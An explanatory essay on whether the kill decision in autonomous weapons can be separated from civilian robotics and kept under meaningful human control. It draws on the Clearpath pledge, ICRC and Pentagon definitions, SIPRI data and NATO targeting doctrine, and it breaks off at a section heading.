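# Separating the decision to kill from a robot's other functions, and keeping that decision under human control

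## The claim about robots and killing, and the terms needed to judge it

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Campaigners and journalists call these weapons killer robots, but few of them look like robots. The category includes some missiles and the automatic guns that defend warships. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still disagree on whether the world needs new rules.

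These weapons share much of their technology with machines that aren't meant to harm anyone. A self-driving car also senses its surroundings, recognises objects, plans a path and moves without a person at the controls, so an overly broad treaty could also restrict useful robots. Supporters of limits answer that only one application of robotics needs a machine that decides to kill, and that lawmakers can ban or restrict that function without harming other applications. This argument is especially important to engineers who want the weapons banned but also want to keep building robots.

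### A robot maker draws a line

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned land and water vehicles, took up this argument in 2014. Engineering graduates of the University of Waterloo had founded the company in 2009, starting with a robot to clear minefields, and its clients came to include the Canadian and US defence departments, Google and MIT. According to Robohub's *Clearpath's public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014), the staff spent an afternoon just before Christmas 2013 debating lethal autonomous weapons, and an internal poll followed. On 13 August 2014 Ryan Gariepy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, published an open letter saying that Clearpath would not build such weapons and that states should ban them. *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, includes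 the full letter. The Campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began work in 2013, believed that no company had made such a declaration before.

Gariepy said Clearpath would continue to supply armed forces with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance and search and rescue. But he ruled out systems that can take potentially lethal action without a human making the final decision. He also argued that robotics could do without them, writing that killer robots are not "a necessary step on the road to self-driving cars", to robot caregivers or to safer factories.

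He defended the pledge in 2015 at a side event to the UN talks in Geneva. The New Atlantis (2015) quoted his line about self-driving cars again and reported his other reasons. Designers of robots trade capability against predictability, he said, and he expected armies to press for capability. He pointed to neural networks that mistake meaningless patterns for familiar objects, or that stop recognising a picture after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. He also thought the parts for a killer robot were cheap enough for mass production. These are reasons to fear the weapons, while his remark about self-driving cars concerns what the rest of robotics would lose by giving them up, so a person could accept either argument without the other.

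Clearpath's letter presented the pledge as a risk to the business, but The New Atlantis doubted that the company had more to lose than to gain, and Gariepy admitted that the declaration had helped him recruit good engineers. When the magazine's reporter asked him about borderline cases, he said he would rather have a law settle them. He still held to his position, and in August 2017 he joined other founders of AI and robotics companies in a letter pressing the UN to act (Clearpath Robotics, 2017).

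The argument is slightly older than Clearpath's letter. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield and a campaigner for a ban, made much the same point in May 2014, when the Geneva talks opened. The Express Tribune's *UN talks take aim at 'killer robots'* (2014), an agency report from the first day, reports that he said his vacuum cleaner was fully autonomous and he did not want anyone to stop it. "There is just one thing that we don't want," he said, which he called the kill function. The French ambassador who chaired the talks, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was also anxious to protect civilian work. The technologies were dual-use, meaning they had both civilian and military uses, and he said the talks must not become a way of restricting research.

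People who say that the decision to kill can be separated from the rest of robotics may mean any of three things:

- **The purpose version:** only weapons need a machine that decides to kill.
- **The component version:** the function that makes this decision has its own separate parts.
- **The cost version:** restricting the function costs civilian robotics nothing.

Sharkey's vacuum cleaner and Gariepy's self-driving car mainly illustrate the purpose version. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, also needed the other two in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that the Campaign did not intend to impede civilian autonomy. It wanted to stop research and development only on technology that has no use outside fully autonomous weapons, or that its developers explicitly intend for them. The first criterion assumes that some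 technology has no other use. Gariepy gave a reason to question this in an interview excerpted in Robohub's *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot* (2014). Asked how far off such weapons were, he replied that his firm could build one at once, "with parts I bought off the Internet". The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, uses the overlap between civilian and weapons technology to argue against a ban, which it considers unachievable. Its *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* warns that unscrupulous states and armed groups could repurpose civilian autonomous systems while everyone else pursued a ban.

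### What makes a weapon autonomous

The two most important definitions come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, and the US Department of Defense. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines autonomous weapon systems as those that, once activated, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". In the ICRC's description, a person activates or launches the weapon, which then strikes when information its sensors collect from the surroundings fits a generalised target profile, a stored description such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

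A profile can be a description, carried by an anti-ship missile, that a particular vessel may or may not fit. For example, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin developed for the US military, can identify ships by the signals they send out, according to Popular Science's *The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots*.

American policy uses nearly the same core wording. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that replaced one from 2012, treats a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a system may still find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time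 the shot and steer the munition in, but the operator must decide which target, or which specific group of targets, to engage.

A specific group here means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a given model. So a missile that an operator sends against one formation is semi-autonomous, while a missile that finds and hits any tank of a given model is autonomous. The hardware might be the same in both cases, because the definition of a semi-autonomous system depends on intended use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously enter service as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. An update of the directive was pending when that analysis appeared in July 2026.

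Both definitions depend on what the weapon does in an attack, so a weapon that flies, navigates and refuels by itself may still fall outside them. Diplomats call the relevant functions "critical functions", though they have never quite agreed on the list. An expert meeting that the ICRC convened in 2014 used four: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The term now covers selecting a target and applying force to it, and some states add identifying it. The length of the list matters to anyone who hopes to restrict only the critical functions, because many civilian machines acquire and track objects without needing to attack them. The kill decision, which is narrower still, is the choice to apply lethal force to a particular person or object at a particular time and place.

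Military writers also sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. The Samsung sentry robot that South Korea was using in 2014 could spot unusual activity and question an intruder, but needed a controller's authorisation to shoot. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, works this way. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. The anti-personnel mine is an old and simple example, since it goes off when its victim steps on it.

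These labels do not match the definitions neatly. Phalanx is autonomous under the American definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In the *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), however, the committee, a group of academics and other specialists who favour a ban, declined to call Phalanx and similar defences fully autonomous, because they repeat a small set of programmed actions in uncluttered surroundings under constant human watch. It thought they might be acceptable when used against military objects. The US directive does not cover mines. The scope of a proposal to ban "autonomous weapons" is therefore uncertain until its drafters say whether it includes Phalanx and mines.

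### The rules of war and the Geneva forum

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and already applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC holds that the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, are responsible for complying with the law. Three IHL rules come up constantly.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct their attacks only at the former. In a 2012 statement that the ICRC reprints in its casebook, Thomas Nash, Richard Moyes and Matthew Bolton argued that weapons that go off in the presence of their victim, such as mines, can rarely meet this rule.

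Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. No formula determines when harm is excessive, and as Human Rights Watch (2016) points out, commanders have to make the judgement during operations as well as when they draw up the overall plan.

The rule on precautions in attack requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. These steps include checking that the target is what it seems to be and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be.

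States discuss whether these rules are enough at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or prohibits weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The weapons its protocols cover include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because it came before any army had used them in battle. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that most others support. Its members began informal expert meetings in May 2014. In December 2016 they agreed to convene a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) the following year (Fortune, 2016). The GGE has since drafted possible elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, and according to Anews it has a new mandate for 2027 and 2028.

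### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The best-known phrase in these talks, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Its *Killer Robots* introduced the idea in April 2013, in a critique of British policy. A minister had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

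Somebody sets the parameters of every weapon's mission, so a government can claim human control over almost any weapon. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out such claims. Article 36 held that setting parameters was plainly not enough, and listed three minimum requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's effects in that area. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

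Article 36 tied meaningful human control to individual attacks. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. In November 2013, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, Article 36 asked diplomats at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. By the end of the first expert meeting six months later, the need for such control over targeting and attack decisions had become the main point of agreement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*.

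As the phrase spread, UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that people were using it without the words "over individual attacks", and might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. An officer who can switch off a ship's gun controls the system but may not have considered any particular object it fires at. The United States has a directive that instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that this standard has lacked a clear definition.

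## Sorting a robot's functions: which ones only a weapon needs

A robot that moves around on its own repeatedly senses its surroundings, uses a program to decide what to do next, and carries out the decision with motors or other devices. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, used this scheme to examine military machines for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They advised diplomats to stop asking how autonomous a weapon is as a whole, because a weapon can navigate without help while a person still picks its targets. They looked at each function separately because they saw little legal or ethical risk in autonomous navigation and much more in autonomous targeting.

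### What robots have in common

A robot senses its surroundings by collecting data with a camera, radar or microphone and running a program that interprets the data, often by looking for patterns that resemble stored examples. A control system then chooses an action. The simplest control systems follow fixed rules. A landmine has one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two limits. A robot vacuum cleaner may also follow fixed rules, but it can use a map of the floor. More advanced control systems compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, does this to find the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target that somebody has already chosen. The robot then acts through its end-effectors, the engineers' term for the parts that exert force on the world. Boulanin and Verbruggen's examples are wheels,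 legs, wings, grippers and weapons.

The vacuum cleaner that Noel Sharkey wanted to protect may well have a more elaborate control system than a landmine, although only the mine kills people. The Meteor missile's control system is more elaborate than either, but the missile uses it to reach a target, not to choose one. A treaty that restricted robots by how elaborate their control systems are would restrict the vacuum cleaner before the mine.

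The table below compares four kinds of machine on each function of a mobile robot. The treaty debate depends on the last row, although that row isn't an engineering function.

| Function | Delivery robot | Self-driving car | Farm machine | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing the surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locating itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it moves |
| Planning a route | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it moves |
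| Moving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, but mines and fixed guns stay put |
| Recognising objects | Yes: people, kerbs, doors | Yes: people, vehicles, signs | If it treats plants one by one | Usually, but a mine only measures weight |
| Tracking | Yes: people crossing its path | Yes: other road users | Sometimes: people and animals nearby | If the target moves |
| Deciding to act | When to stop or release a parcel | When to brake or steer away | Which plant to spray or cut | Which target to attack, and when |
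| Acting | Stops, opens its lid | Brakes, steers | Sprays, cuts or burns | Fires, dives or detonates |
| Authority to use force against people or military objects | No | No | No | Yes |

Civilian robots need every function down to tracking, and some need them more than weapons do. A self-driving car in a city centre faces far more obstacles than a drone in an empty sky. Recognition software is easy to adapt between civilian and military use. *In Defence of Combat Robots*, a Quillette essay against a ban, gives the example of Seeing AI, a Microsoft phone app that describes people and objects to users with poor sight. The essay argued that armed forces could train similar software to report tanks and infantry, and that they were already adapting civilian object recognition for targeting and civilian mapping for navigation.

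Weapons designers can also add one function without adding the next. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2018), Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, described uncrewed boats that the US Office of Naval Research had tested on the James River in Virginia. The boats drove themselves and moved as a coordinated group. The Navy said it would arm such boats in future but that people would still control the weapons, at least for the time being. Under this arrangement, the boats perform every function in the table up to and including "moving", and a person decides whether to attack.

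Tracking and deciding are harder to separate in words than in a table. Heather Roff, a researcher on military AI, asked in an article from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, whether "select" in the Pentagon's definition means "detect" or "select". Every delivery robot detects objects, but only a weapon chooses one to attack. According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), the GGE's 2026 definition of lethal autonomous weapons covers systems capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Delivery robots also identify people, but the definition doesn't cover them because a system has to do all three things. If drafters restricted each function separately, the restrictions would apply to delivery robots too.

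### What SIPRI counted in 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen also tried to find out how often military machines perform each function by themselves. By April 2017 their dataset held 381 systems, of which 195 were unarmed and 175 were armed. They could not establish whether the other 11 carried weapons.

Movement was the most common autonomous function, found in 277 systems. These included 184 unarmed systems (about 94 per cent of all unarmed systems) and 83 armed systems (47 per cent of all armed systems). Autonomy at some stage of targeting, from identifying a target to attacking it, appeared in 154 systems. Of these, 130 were armed (74 per cent of all armed systems), 23 were unarmed (12 per cent of all unarmed systems) and one was uncertain.

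These figures support the idea that the functions can be separated, though some unarmed machines also have targeting software. Most of these are used for reconnaissance. The MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance drone, can detect and classify possible targets, send pictures of them to its operators and mark them for a separate weapon to strike.

Having targeting software is also very different from attacking without a person's approval. The 154 systems divide as follows:

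| What the system does with its targeting software | Systems |
|---|---|
| Proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Proposes targets, but may or may not also attack by itself | 31 |
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Carries no weapon, or may carry none | 24 |

The 49 systems that could attack by themselves made up about 13 per cent of the dataset. Most of them protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, and crews used the automatic mode only when a person would have been too slow. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to be able to find and attack targets by themselves. These are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it.

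The dataset covered twelve large arms-producing countries, relied on public sources such as brochures and news reports, and left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, so it is not a complete count of machines with autonomous functions. Because it included only such machines, it also cannot be used to work out what share of all weapons has these functions.

More recent surveys cover fewer systems. The *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) describes 24 loitering munitions. In the accompanying report, Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode found that in most existing models the system designates a target and a person authorises the strike, according to Royal Holloway, where Watts works. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) covers ten weapons and the companies making them. It reported that the United States, Western Europe,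 South Korea and Israel used to lead the field, but that producers in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had joined them, and that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry was adding autonomous functions to its products. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for new rules, listed several manufacturers of autonomous weapons but acknowledged that independently verified accounts of the weapons' use in combat were limited.

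### One formula for a car and a weapon

The difference between a civilian robot and a weapon is easiest to see in the rule that turns recognition into action. Suppose that a program estimates the probability *p* that a person is standing in front of a machine. Acting when nobody is there has a cost, *C_false*. Failing to act when somebody is there also has a cost, *C_miss*. If the machine acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_false*. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × *C_miss*. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

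*p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. For a car, acting means braking. If needless braking counts as a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian as a loss of 999, the threshold is 1/1000, so the car brakes whenever *p* is above 0.001. It will often brake for shadows and plastic bags, and its designers accept this because hitting a pedestrian is so much worse.

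For a weapon, acting means firing, and *p* is the probability that what it has detected is a lawful target. If we assign a loss of 99 to firing at someone or something that is not a lawful target, and a loss of 1 to holding fire against a lawful one, the weapon should fire only when *p* is above a threshold of 0.99. Even then, if the estimates are accurate, a weapon that fires right at the threshold will be wrong one time in a hundred.

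The same camera and much of the same recognition software could serve both machines. The machines differ in how serious each mistake is, what action they end with, and what *p* measures. This last difference makes the weapon's problem harder, because a camera can show whether a person is present, but whether that person is a lawful target depends on who they are and what they are doing, including whether they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The target recognition software that Boulanin and Verbruggen found in service compared sensor data with a library of stored signatures. It recognised tanks by their shape and height, submarines by their sound, and missiles by their speed or radio emissions. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used it to detect people, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian, though one retired model, Samsung's SGR-A1, could recognise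 raised arms as a sign of surrender.

A high threshold also helps only if the software's confidence estimate is accurate. Gariepy warned that vision software can mistake meaningless images for familiar objects, and in one experiment that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, it did so with more than 99 per cent confidence. Such an error would exceed the weapon's threshold of 0.99, while in a car that brakes at 0.001 it would cause an unnecessary stop.

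Someone also has to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake. The car's designer can start from accident statistics, though putting a price on a life is never comfortable. The weapon's designer has to decide how many missed military opportunities equal the wrongful killing of one civilian, and no agreed scale exists for this. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought it debatable whether anyone could, or should, put the legal rules on proportionality and precautions into terms that a computer can reason with. The Quillette writer was more confident. He suggested that a table matching each kind of target to a suitable weapon would settle the simpler cases, and he thought harder ones, such as a tank beside a kindergarten, were not impossible. But proportionality depends on whether the harm to civilians is acceptable, and a table that matches a missile to a ship doesn't cover that.

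An inspector also cannot tell from the threshold alone whether a machine is a weapon. The same formula sets the threshold for weapons and other machines, and a weapon's threshold is not always high. For a gun that protects a ship from missiles, as for the car, failing to act may be the worse error, because the ship could be lost. If missing a missile is 99 times as bad as firing needlessly, the gun should fire at anything with a probability above 0.01 of being a missile. When airliners use the same sky, a false alarm becomes much worse, and the threshold has to rise.

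Unlike the other machines in the table, a weapon has a store of target descriptions, a rule for attacking whatever matches them, the authority to apply this rule to people or military objects, and a munition. The three versions of the separation claim depend on whether only weapons have these things, whether these things have their own parts, and whether restricting them affects anyone else.

### The purpose version: weeders, starfish and police robots

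Some machines that aren't weapons also decide to kill, so the claim that only weapons need this function is false if taken literally. Some farm machines photograph the ground, tell weeds from crops and kill the weeds with herbicide or a laser. Queensland University of Technology developed an underwater robot, COTSbot, to recognise crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and give them a lethal injection. Each of these machines searches for a kind of living thing, compares its images with a stored description and kills what matches, without a person approving each kill. The threshold formula also applies to them. If destroying a crop plant by mistake is about as bad as leaving a weed alive, the machine should act whenever *p* is above 0.5.

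A laser weeder therefore does nearly everything that the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon describe. The definitions exclude it because they begin with the word "weapon", which refers to the machine's purpose. If a drafter dropped that word to be more technical and regulated "systems that select and engage targets", the treaty would cover farm equipment. The purpose version should be worded more narrowly, to say that only a weapon needs to decide to use force against people or military objects.

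Police robots are a test of this narrower claim, because the police sometimes use lethal force but are not an army. In July 2016 police in Dallas, Texas, used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a cornered gunman who had shot dead five officers. An officer operated the robot remotely, and people decided whom to kill and when. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the city's police use remotely operated robots to kill in extreme emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after public protest.

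Both cases raised serious questions about arming the police, but neither is a counterexample to the narrower claim. The police wanted to keep officers at a distance from an armed suspect, and remote control was enough for that. The cases do show that a treaty limited to the conduct of war would not cover some of the places where lethal robots could appear. If a police force did want a robot that chose its own human targets, most people would still call it a weapon. The narrower claim is partly true by definition, since any machine that decides to use force against people counts as a weapon.

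SIPRI's figures suggest that even many weapons with targeting software don't need to make the decision to kill, since 50 of the 154 systems left it to a person. The military need for a weapon to decide was clearest in defence against incoming projectiles, where a person cannot react in time. These defences normally target missiles or shells, not people.

### The component version: hobby software in armed drones

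The component version, that the function has its own separate parts, is the weakest of the three as a guide to hardware. Privacy International (2026), a British organisation that campaigns on surveillance, does not regard autonomous weapons as a distinct category of technology. It says a weapon becomes autonomous when somebody adds or upgrades software that identifies, selects and engages targets. An inspector might find no part in such a weapon that a remotely operated one lacks. Lundgren and Wood point out that the usual definition even covers purely mechanical devices, so the kill function need not involve a computer.

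Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 shows how much of an armed drone can come from civilian robotics. In the attack, which the Ukrainian security service called Operation Spider's Web, small drones struck long-range bombers at bases hundreds of miles from Ukraine. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the drones used ArduPilot, an autopilot program that anyone can download. Armed drones had used it before. It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* traces the program to an early prototype that Chris Anderson, one of its creators, built with a Lego robotics kit. Anderson, who was surprised by the software's use in the attack, launched a website for amateur drone builders in 2007, and volunteers have developed the software since.

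ArduPilot handled the functions in the upper rows of the table, setting the flight paths and managing the navigation much as it does for a hobbyist's aircraft. The program did not need to contain anything about bombers. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports suggesting that the Ukrainians had also used AI, trained on old Russian planes in museums, to direct the drones at the aircraft, but cautions that the full details were not yet known. The operation is good evidence of where the navigation came from, but it doesn't establish that any drone chose its own target. Its planners had decided to attack bombers on particular airfields long before the drones took off.

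If the reports about the museum aircraft are right, the case partly supports the component version, because the navigation was civilian software but the aiming needed data about its particular targets. Target data may be the most distinctive part of an autonomous weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that armed forces often keep it classified, and that its scarcity had slowed the development of target recognition even where the sensors were good enough. A car's pedestrian detector doesn't need pictures of enemy bombers, but the pictures it learns from could also train weapon software that only has to find a human being, so target data is least distinctive where the target is a person.

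The link between the software and the trigger could also be made a separate part. In a conventional design, an engineer can find the place where a recognised target leads to a command to fire, and require a person's approval there. Machine learning could make this place harder to find. If a designer trained a single neural network to turn camera images into firing commands, the rule for attacking would be spread through the network, and nobody could remove it and keep the recognition. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that machine learning in weapons was still experimental, largely because people could not predict what such systems would do. The reported aiming software in Operation Spider's Web suggests that this caution has not lasted.

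Modern weapons combine many autonomous capabilities, and an error in one can cause errors in others, according to a note published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (Conn, 2025). A drone that miscalculates its position may apply a sound targeting rule to the wrong building. So a reviewer checking whether a targeting function is safe has to test the shared functions too, even if a treaty doesn't regulate them.

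It is easier to identify the functions that only a weapon needs than the parts. An engineer can usually say which step of a process chooses a target, and can design a machine that leaves this step to a person. But that step needs no special chip that a customs officer could look for, and its software may be a civilian recognition program with a new set of examples and a different command at the end. This explains how Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath could say both that self-driving cars did not need killer robots and that he could build a killer robot from parts he had bought online.

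### The cost version: what restriction would take from civilian robotics

In making its pledge, Clearpath assumed that a robotics company could give up the kill decision and keep the rest of its business. Whether the whole field could do the same became part of a wider dispute in the summer of 2015. On 28 July, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who helped publish the letter, reported in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015) that more than 2,700 researchers in the two fields had signed it by mid-August.

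Opposition to the letter came within days. Evan Ackerman, who covered robotics for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, had already argued against a pre-emptive ban when Human Rights Watch first proposed one, in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. In *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why*, Ackerman (2015) argued that nobody will be able to prevent armed autonomous robots from existing, so people should work on making them ethical. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* sided with him, agreeing that a ban would mean nothing to anyone who wanted to build such a robot. Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had supported the campaign in its early days and then changed his mind, called the letter misguided and perhaps reckless in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015).

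Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Walsh, three of the letter's supporters, defended a ban in IEEE Spectrum. In an article that Georgia Tech (2015) recirculated, another contributor to the magazine thought their call premature because autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

Much of this dispute was about whether a ban could work and whether robots might fight more humanely than people. Ackerman's objection still matters to the argument that a ban would harm civilian robotics, though he did not make that argument himself. He expected the technology to remain so widely available that a ban would achieve nothing. Patrick Lin, a philosopher with some sympathy for a ban, had a similar doubt. Stanford CIS's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him as saying that any AI research, from autonomous cars to chatbots, could end up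 serving war, and that "it’s a short hop from innocent research to weaponization".

The open letter warned that the weapons themselves could harm civilian research by causing a public backlash against AI, which would deprive society of its benefits. It also compared AI researchers with chemists and biologists, who had broadly supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is a good one, since chemistry has survived. But the Chemical Weapons Convention requires civilian plants that handle certain substances to declare them and accept inspections, so the precedent suggests only that the burden of a ban can be bearable.

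The treaty proposed in Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) would prohibit developing and producing fully autonomous weapons as well as using them, so it would have to apply to laboratories. Steve Goose's assurance that the ban would spare civilian work rested on two criteria: whether a technology has any other use, and what its developers explicitly intend. The first would restrict very little, because so few components have no other use. The second would protect an honest civilian laboratory almost completely, but it would also protect a dishonest one that hid its intentions.

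The main difficulty with the cost version is that someone who ignored the restriction would use the same sensors, recognition software and autopilots that it must leave alone to avoid burdening civilian robotics. Controls on this shared technology would make evasion harder, but they would also burden every maker of cars and delivery robots. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the GGE to look for ways to stop controls on lethal autonomy from inhibiting civilian innovation, and also for ways to stop armed groups from turning civilian technology into weapons. Progress on either aim could easily hinder the other.

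The objection is weaker against a treaty that mainly aims to bind governments. An army that wants thousands of reliable autonomous weapons has to order them, test them and train with them, which is harder to hide than a small group adapting a hobby drone. Such a treaty could restrict what armed forces buy and use without controlling autopilots. It would do little to stop the small group, but that group would be no easier to stop without a treaty.

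Civilian robotics probably wouldn't lose much research money either. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that civilian industry led innovation in autonomy and that arms companies had far less to spend on it. A Quillette article put the military share of AI work at about two per cent, but this was inferred from defence's share of the world economy, which is a crude method. Military money has helped civilian robots. The Pentagon's research agency ran races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007 that gave the self-driving car industry many of its early engineers. But those vehicles had to navigate a desert and traffic, so a restriction on choosing targets would not have stopped the races.

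Firms that sell similar machines to armies and civilian customers have the most to lose. A company whose patrol robot recognises intruders for a warehouse might have to show that a military buyer could not easily connect the same software to a gun. The engineering work and paperwork would burden a small company more than a large arms manufacturer.

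## Finding the point at which a target is chosen

People narrow the choice of target before an autonomous weapon matches an object to its target profile and fires. They decide what kinds of thing to attack, where to look for them and when to launch. A treaty that leaves the kill decision to a person has to specify which of these choices counts as that decision.

### How armed forces narrow the choice

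In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, compares the diplomats' idea of selecting a target with how NATO forces do it. Sari finds no single moment of choice in military doctrine. Staff start with many possible targets and eliminate most of them through a series of tests.

Planners follow a formal process for targets they already know about. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts collect information about particular places, units or people, and other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent. Reviewers then validate each target by checking whether attacking it would be lawful. The force commander approves a ranked list and sends it to the units that will attack. Weeks may pass between the review and the attack,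 so the crew must still confirm, just before firing, that what they are about to attack is the target on the list.

When a target turns up unexpectedly, forces use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO's version adds a step for exploiting the results of an attack. To see who narrows the choice at each step, imagine a rocket launcher has fired from a wood and a unit wants to destroy it before it gets away.

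At the find step, a commander sends a surveillance drone over the wood, which rules out every vehicle elsewhere, and the drone's operator or its software picks out three vehicles among the trees. At the fix step, analysts work out exactly where and what the vehicles are, and discard two because they are lorries. At the track step, the operator or a tracking program follows the remaining vehicle without a break, so that nobody confuses it with another when it reaches a road. At the target step, an officer with the authority to order the attack approves it after considering whether the vehicle is a lawful target, whether the rules of engagement allow an attack and how many civilians it might harm. At the engage step, a crew fires. At the assess step, analysts study the result and a commander decides whether to strike again.

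People made most of the choices in this example, but software could contribute at every step. Project Maven, a US military programme, already uses image recognition to find and classify objects in drone video and satellite pictures. According to Sari, no existing system automates the whole process. Checking the quality of intelligence is one of the harder parts to automate, because someone has to judge whether a source is credible.

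### Four choices behind one strike

With an autonomous weapon, the officer approves the attack before the weapon has found anything, so nobody considers the particular vehicle before the weapon hits it. Four choices replace the single approval, and different people may make them at different times.

Somebody, perhaps an engineer or an intelligence analyst, writes the target profile and sets how closely an object must match it, possibly years before the attack. A commander chooses the area and the period in which the weapon may strike, and an operator activates it. Minutes or hours later, the software finds an object that matches the profile, and the weapon attacks.

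Together, these people choose a set of possible targets, which is everything that matches the profile inside the area while the weapon is active. The final match selects one of them. If the set contains only one target and the operator knows what it is, a person has chosen the target. If it contains twenty, people have accepted that the weapon may hit any of them, and the machine determines which one it hits.

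The set of possible targets also includes objects that the software misidentifies. An operator who authorises attacks on rocket launchers is really authorising attacks on anything the software classifies as a rocket launcher, perhaps including a lorry loaded with pipes. The set usually grows with the area searched and the length of the search. The same munition leaves far less of the choice of target to the machine if it searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes than if it searches a town for a day.

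The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition of an autonomous weapon suggests a practical test, which is whether the user knows, after activation, which target the weapon will strike, when and where. The user of an autonomous weapon does not fully know, because the weapon's sensors trigger the strike. An artillery crew may not know who is standing where its shell will land, but it has chosen the place and time, and no sensor reading will change them. A weapon is not autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that somebody has already defined. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but treats software that only advises a person as a separate subject.

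A user may pass part of the test. Someone who switches on an automatic gun to protect a building knows roughly where it will fire, but not at what or when. A treaty drafter who adopted the test would have to say how exact the user's knowledge must be.

### The American categories

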